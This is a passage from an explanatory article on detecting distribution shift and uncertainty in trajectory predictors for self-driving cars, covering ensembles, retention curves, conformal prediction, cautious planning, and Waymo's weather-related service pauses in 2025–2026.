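An ensemble is a group of models that can help to tell these cases apart. Developers train several copies of a network from different random starting weights. The copies tend to agree where the training data is plentiful and may disagree elsewhere. If M models give crossing the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with an average of p̄, their disagreement is

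disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Here H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. H(p̄) is the total uncertainty, and the average of the separate H(pₘ) estimates the data uncertainty. The table applies this to three invented cases with five models:

| Situation | Crossing probabilities | Total | Data | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kerb where half the people cross | 50% from all five | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
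| Unfamiliar kerb | 10%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 90% | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Wet kerb with the same tracks as a dry one | 21% from all five | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |

Total uncertainty is the same at the familiar and unfamiliar kerbs, so an alarm based on it could not distinguish them. An alarm based on disagreement could, but it would not go off at the wet kerb from the earlier example, because there is no disagreement there.

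In the weather-forecasting task described earlier, Malinin and colleagues found that total uncertainty detected unfamiliar climates with an AUROC of only 66 to 67%, compared with up to 84% for disagreement. However, total uncertainty was slightly better at identifying individual mistakes.

Shao and colleagues measured how far apart the paths predicted by five models were at each time step. At unfamiliar junctions, both this spread and the forecast error increased. The ensemble of five models was also better than Monte Carlo dropout, which uses one network and switches off random parts of it for each forecast. At the Tianjin junction, the average error was 0.39 metres for the ensemble and 0.48 metres for dropout.

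However, the spread also increased with a road user's speed and acceleration in familiar traffic. A large spread may therefore mean only that a vehicle is moving fast, and a pedestrian standing at the kerb may get a small spread just before she steps into the road.

### Retention curves

Some detectors flag unfamiliar scenes, and others flag forecasts likely to be wrong. AUROC usually measures success at the first task, and a retention curve measures success at the second.

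To draw the curve, researchers sort the forecasts by the model's uncertainty score. Starting with the most uncertain, they replace the forecasts one by one with the true path, as if a human had supplied the answer, and recalculate the average error each time. If the uncertainty scores are good, the largest errors disappear first.

Suppose four forecasts have errors of 4, 2, 1 and 1 metres:

| Forecasts replaced | Largest errors first | Random order, on average | Smallest errors first |
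|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| 1 | 1.00 m | 1.50 m | 1.75 m |
| 2 | 0.50 m | 1.00 m | 1.50 m |
| 3 | 0.25 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 4 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Area under the curve | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

A smaller area is better. But halving every error would also halve the area, even if the uncertainty scores were useless.

This affects how to interpret the Shifts Challenge results, because Yandex ranked the entries by this area, using the likelihood score cNLL as the error. The baseline had an area of 10.57 and a cNLL of 65.2, while the winner had an area of 2.57 and a cNLL of 15.7. The area was about 16% of the cNLL for both, so the winner's lead seems to come from more accurate forecasts, not from better identification of the wrong ones.

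### From chance to 71%

The Shifts baselines' AUROC was near chance in the final test, at 50.9 to 52.8%. It was based on a score that averaged the models' confidence in the proposed paths, which reflected total uncertainty and did not directly measure disagreement between the models.

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, looked for unfamiliar scenes inside the network instead. Their predictor's encoder summarises each agent and its surroundings as a vector h of 128 numbers. After training the predictor, they fitted a mixture of six Gaussians to the vectors from the training scenes:

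q(h) = Σ_c φ_c N(h; μ_c, Σ_c)

Each Gaussian c has a weight φ_c, a centre μ_c and a spread Σ_c. The alarm score is −log q(h), which is high when h lies far from the training vectors. This latent Gaussian mixture reached an AUROC of 56.8%, or 59.3% with a version of the predictor that used a fixed spread around its paths. The researchers chose the number of Gaussians using shifted development scenes, which gave the method a small advantage.

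They also trained a small network to estimate the error of each forecast. Ranking forecasts by these estimates gave an area under the retention curve for weighted error of 0.232, compared with 0.536 for a random order and 0.190 for a perfect one, or 88% of the possible improvement. But the estimates' AUROC for detecting shifted scenes was 52.3%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Error estimates can therefore identify many bad forecasts without reliably detecting unfamiliar scenes.

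This error estimate was almost as useful in the shifted scenes, where its area was 44% of the random value, as in Moscow, where it was 43%. Together the two detectors added 0.14 milliseconds to each calculation, about 5%, whereas running five complete models would add 400%.

### Forecasting the Past, step by step

A large forecast error would be a natural warning sign, but the car can't measure it until the future has happened. *Forecasting the Past* avoids the wait by testing the model on movement that the car has already observed. On the Shifts data, the method works as follows:

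1. The researchers take a trained predictor and freeze its encoder, so its ordinary forecasts stay the same.
2. They split each five-second history of 25 positions into the first 12 and the last 13.
3. They stretch both parts to 25 positions by interpolation, because the network expects that length.
4. They train a second decoder to forecast the later part from the earlier part and the map, using only familiar scenes.
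5. On the road, the system makes this forecast and compares it with the later part, which it already has. The result is a loss L, the negative log-likelihood.
6. It calculates how strongly L would respond to small changes in the numbers h that enter the decoder's last layer. The size of this gradient is the alarm score:

S = ‖∇ₕ L‖

A large score means that a small change in the network's internal description of the scene would greatly change the loss.

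The gradient can rank scenes differently from the loss itself. Take a simplified decoder that predicts one position directly from h, with a fixed spread σ. Leaving out a constant, an error of e metres gives

L = e²/(2σ²) + ln σ,  S = |e|/σ²

An error of 1 metre with a predicted spread of 1 metre gives a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of 1. If both are 0.2 metres, the loss is lower, at −1.1, but the gradient is 5. The gradient therefore gives more weight to errors when the predicted spread is small.

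This difference mattered greatly on the Shifts data, where the gradient reached an AUROC of 71.0% and the loss only 51.0%. The choice of layer also mattered. The gradient for all the decoder's parameters together reached only 58.7%.

The researchers then created artificial shifts in Argoverse 1 by removing some movements from the training data. The table compares their method with the best of three standard detectors:

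| Movement removed from training | Best standard detector | *Forecasting the Past* |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| Speeds above the median | 70.8% | 79.2% |

These results are less reliable than those on Shifts. They varied more between training runs, and the unfamiliar movements often produced smaller gradients than the familiar ones. In those cases, an alarm triggered by large gradients would flag the wrong scenes. The researchers blame unstable training after they removed so many examples, but a developer without examples of the shift could not know in advance whether to look for large or small gradients. The speed test is also rather easy, since flagging every vehicle above a set speed would probably catch most of the fast ones.

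The method did much better at predicting crashes in a simple driving simulator. One second before impact, it separated collisions from safe driving with an AUROC of 96.1% at an intersection and 95.8% at a roundabout. At 36 km/h, a one-second warning leaves the car 10 metres to stop, which is enough for an immediate emergency stop on the dry road in the earlier example (7.3 metres) but not on the wet one (12.7 metres).

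### What 71% means on the road

An AUROC of 71% does not mean that the alarm is right 71% of the time. The number of false alarms depends on where developers set the threshold. If the scores for familiar and shifted scenes both follow bell curves of the same width, the trade-off is:

| Detector | AUROC | Shifted scenes caught if 5% of familiar scenes cause alarms | Familiar scenes that cause alarms if it catches 90% of shifted ones |
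|---|---|---|---|
| Best Shifts baseline | 52.8% | 6% | 88% |
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 56.8% | 8% | 85% |
| *Forecasting the Past* | 71.0% | 19% | 69% |

The problem is worse when shifts are rare. Suppose 310 of every 10,000 scenes are shifted, about the share of rainy scenes in the Shifts data. At the 5% setting, the 71% detector would flag about 60 of them and about 485 familiar scenes, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct.

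The detector could do better with a shift that lasts, such as several minutes of rain, because the car could average the scores from many scenes. Under the same assumptions, averaging 25 independent scenes would raise the AUROC from 71% to over 99%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because scenes from the same street resemble one another. Averaging would not help with a single unusual pedestrian.

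It is also unclear how much the weather contributed to the 71%. At most 21% of the shifted test scenes had precipitation, as calculated earlier. A detector that performed at chance on those scenes could still reach 71% overall by detecting the dry scenes in new cities with an AUROC of 77%. The Moscow comparison proposed earlier would separate the effect of weather from that of new cities.

A car can detect rain more directly with a rain sensor or a camera. This would not show how people are responding to the rain, but it would work even when their tracks look the same as on a dry day.

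### Regions with a promised success rate

An alarm score does not indicate how much room to leave around a pedestrian. Conformal prediction uses past errors to draw a region that should contain the true path at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It can be added to any predictor:

1. Developers set aside n recorded cases that the model did not train on.
2. For each case, they measure the largest gap between each predicted path and the true one at any time step, and keep the gap for the closest path.
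3. They sort these n errors and choose the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the radius r.
4. For a new agent, the system draws a tube of radius r around every predicted path.

With 99 cases, r is the 90th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than r. This holds even for a poor predictor, though its tube is wider.

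The promise holds on average across all cases, so it can fail for a particular kind of case. In the German recordings described earlier, only 7% of pedestrian tracks included a road crossing. A tube that missed every crossing could still contain the other 93% of tracks and meet a 90% target.

A shift removes the guarantee because the new errors come from a different distribution than the old ones. Suppose a model always predicts that people will stay at the kerb, and 20% cross on dry days. A small tube around the kerb meets an 80% coverage target. If 50% cross in the rain, the same tube contains only half the paths.

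For a covariate shift, developers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the situations that have become more common, if they know how much more common those situations are. Reweighting does not correct a conditional shift.

Adaptive versions adjust the tube as the true paths arrive. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule in 2021:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, such as 10%, and αₜ is the rate the system uses to choose the next radius. The value mₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of each adjustment. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the tube, while a success narrows the tube slightly.

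This restores the target rate over the long run, even if the distribution keeps changing. But with α at 10% and γ at 0.01, the average miss rate after 1,000 forecasts is only guaranteed to be within 9.1 percentage points of the target, so it could still be 19%. After 10,000 forecasts the margin is 0.9 points. A short shower may end long before the guarantee becomes useful, and overly wide tubes on dry streets could offset too many misses during the shower. The rule can even produce an infinitely wide tube, which would leave the planner without any path that avoids it.

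### Planning for disagreement

Once models disagree, a planner can choose an action that all of them consider reasonable. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, call their version Robust Imitative Planning. Each model in an ensemble learns from expert driving and gives a candidate plan y a score, log q(y), for how likely an expert would be to drive that way. The cautious version chooses the plan with the best worst score:

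y* = argmax_y minₖ log qₖ(y)

A milder version chooses the plan with the best average score. The two can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Plan near the kerb | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | −1 | −1 | −7 | −3 | −7 |
| Slow down | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Keeping speed has the better average score, but the worst-case rule selects slowing down because model 3 rates keeping speed as very unlike expert driving. The variance of the three scores also serves as a warning that the forecasts may be unreliable.

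The researchers tested this in CARNOVEL, a set of simulated drives with unfamiliar roads. The models had trained in one simulated town without the sharp turns, hills and roundabouts in the test. The table shows the share of drives that reached their destination without a violation or accident:

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM, one model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
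| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The ensemble helped most on hills and roundabouts, though it still failed on more than half of the roundabout drives. On the turns, the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the results. All three tasks change the road rather than the weather. The planners choose the car's path without separately forecasting how pedestrians will move.

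For each method, Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and examined the alarm four seconds before the crash. Disagreement across the ensemble was a useful warning, but the single DIM model's likelihood was not. The car in the opening example also has four seconds before it reaches the pedestrian, which is enough time to stop gently.

When disagreement is too high for any plan to look safe, one proposal is to hand control to a human driver or a simple safe policy. A driverless taxi would need a remote operator or a manoeuvre it can complete by itself.

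### Switching to a simpler predictor

A constant-velocity forecast isn't learned from data, so it can't rely on patterns from one city that don't hold in another. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that switches between this formula and MTR, a transformer. A second network, the router, scores both forecasts in each scene and selects the one with the higher score. The router is trained alongside MTR, so its training examples include MTR's poor early forecasts as well as its better later ones.

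The researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the other, for vehicles only. The table gives average errors in metres, for the closest of up to six paths:

| Method | Waymo to Argoverse | Argoverse to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switch when three MTR models disagree | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Learned router | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |

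The learned router had a lower error than either predictor alone in both directions. Switching by disagreement did worse than always using the better of the two predictors. The router did not recover most of the lost accuracy, since it can only choose between two forecasts that may both be bad. It also made results slightly worse on familiar data.

MTR's error on Argoverse was about 17 times that of the locally trained version, a far larger increase than in the other transfer tests described earlier. Part of this increase may come from differences in how the datasets record or represent traffic. Switching could help much less with a predictor that transfers better.

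Constant velocity is also a poor fallback for the pedestrian at the kerb, because it would discard any crossing path that the learned model had predicted. A safer fallback would keep both possibilities, that she crosses and that she doesn't, and plan for the more dangerous one.

### Slowing down

Malinin and colleagues suggest that a vehicle drive more cautiously or request remote help when uncertainty is high. Slowing down lets the car rely on a shorter forecast, which is usually more accurate. With the earlier values for a wet road and a 1.5-second reaction time, cutting the speed from 10 to 7 metres per second reduces the stopping distance from 27.7 to 16.7 metres and the stopping time from 4.0 to 3.3 seconds.

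A gentle slowdown does little harm if the alarm is false, so developers could set a sensitive threshold for slowing and stricter ones for stopping. But if the 71% detector were set to catch nine in ten shifted scenes, it would also slow the car in 69% of familiar ones.

A car that detects that its forecasts have become unreliable needs to reach a safe place before it stops, because stopping in the road can create a new danger. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis that halted in traffic in a Chinese city, and Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco streets during a power outage.

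### Stopping the service

An operator can also keep its cars off the road before conditions become too difficult. Waymo briefly did this in San Francisco in December 2025 after a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio and ended up in a creek. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator confirmed a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles. Waymo issued a software update, but in May another of its cars drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. Waymo then suspended service in six southern cities. It said its cars can handle heavy rain, but it may pause service during intense rain or when flash floods are possible. It also planned to restrict access to areas at risk of flooding.

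The problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, when Waymo cars blocked flooded streets before the company paused service (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*, 2026). Five days later, Waymo paused service before the next storms arrived (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026).

These incidents concern water on the road. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech explains in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that cars struggle to judge the depth of a puddle. None of the reports attributes a pause to poor forecasts of pedestrians or vehicles. Waymo describes weather forecasts, alerts and live conditions as triggers, and does not mention a predictor's uncertainty.

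Such limits also don't cover ordinary rain, when the service keeps running. Even light rain noticeably slowed walkers in the Hong Kong experiment, so people may start to move differently long before a flood warning takes the cars off the road.
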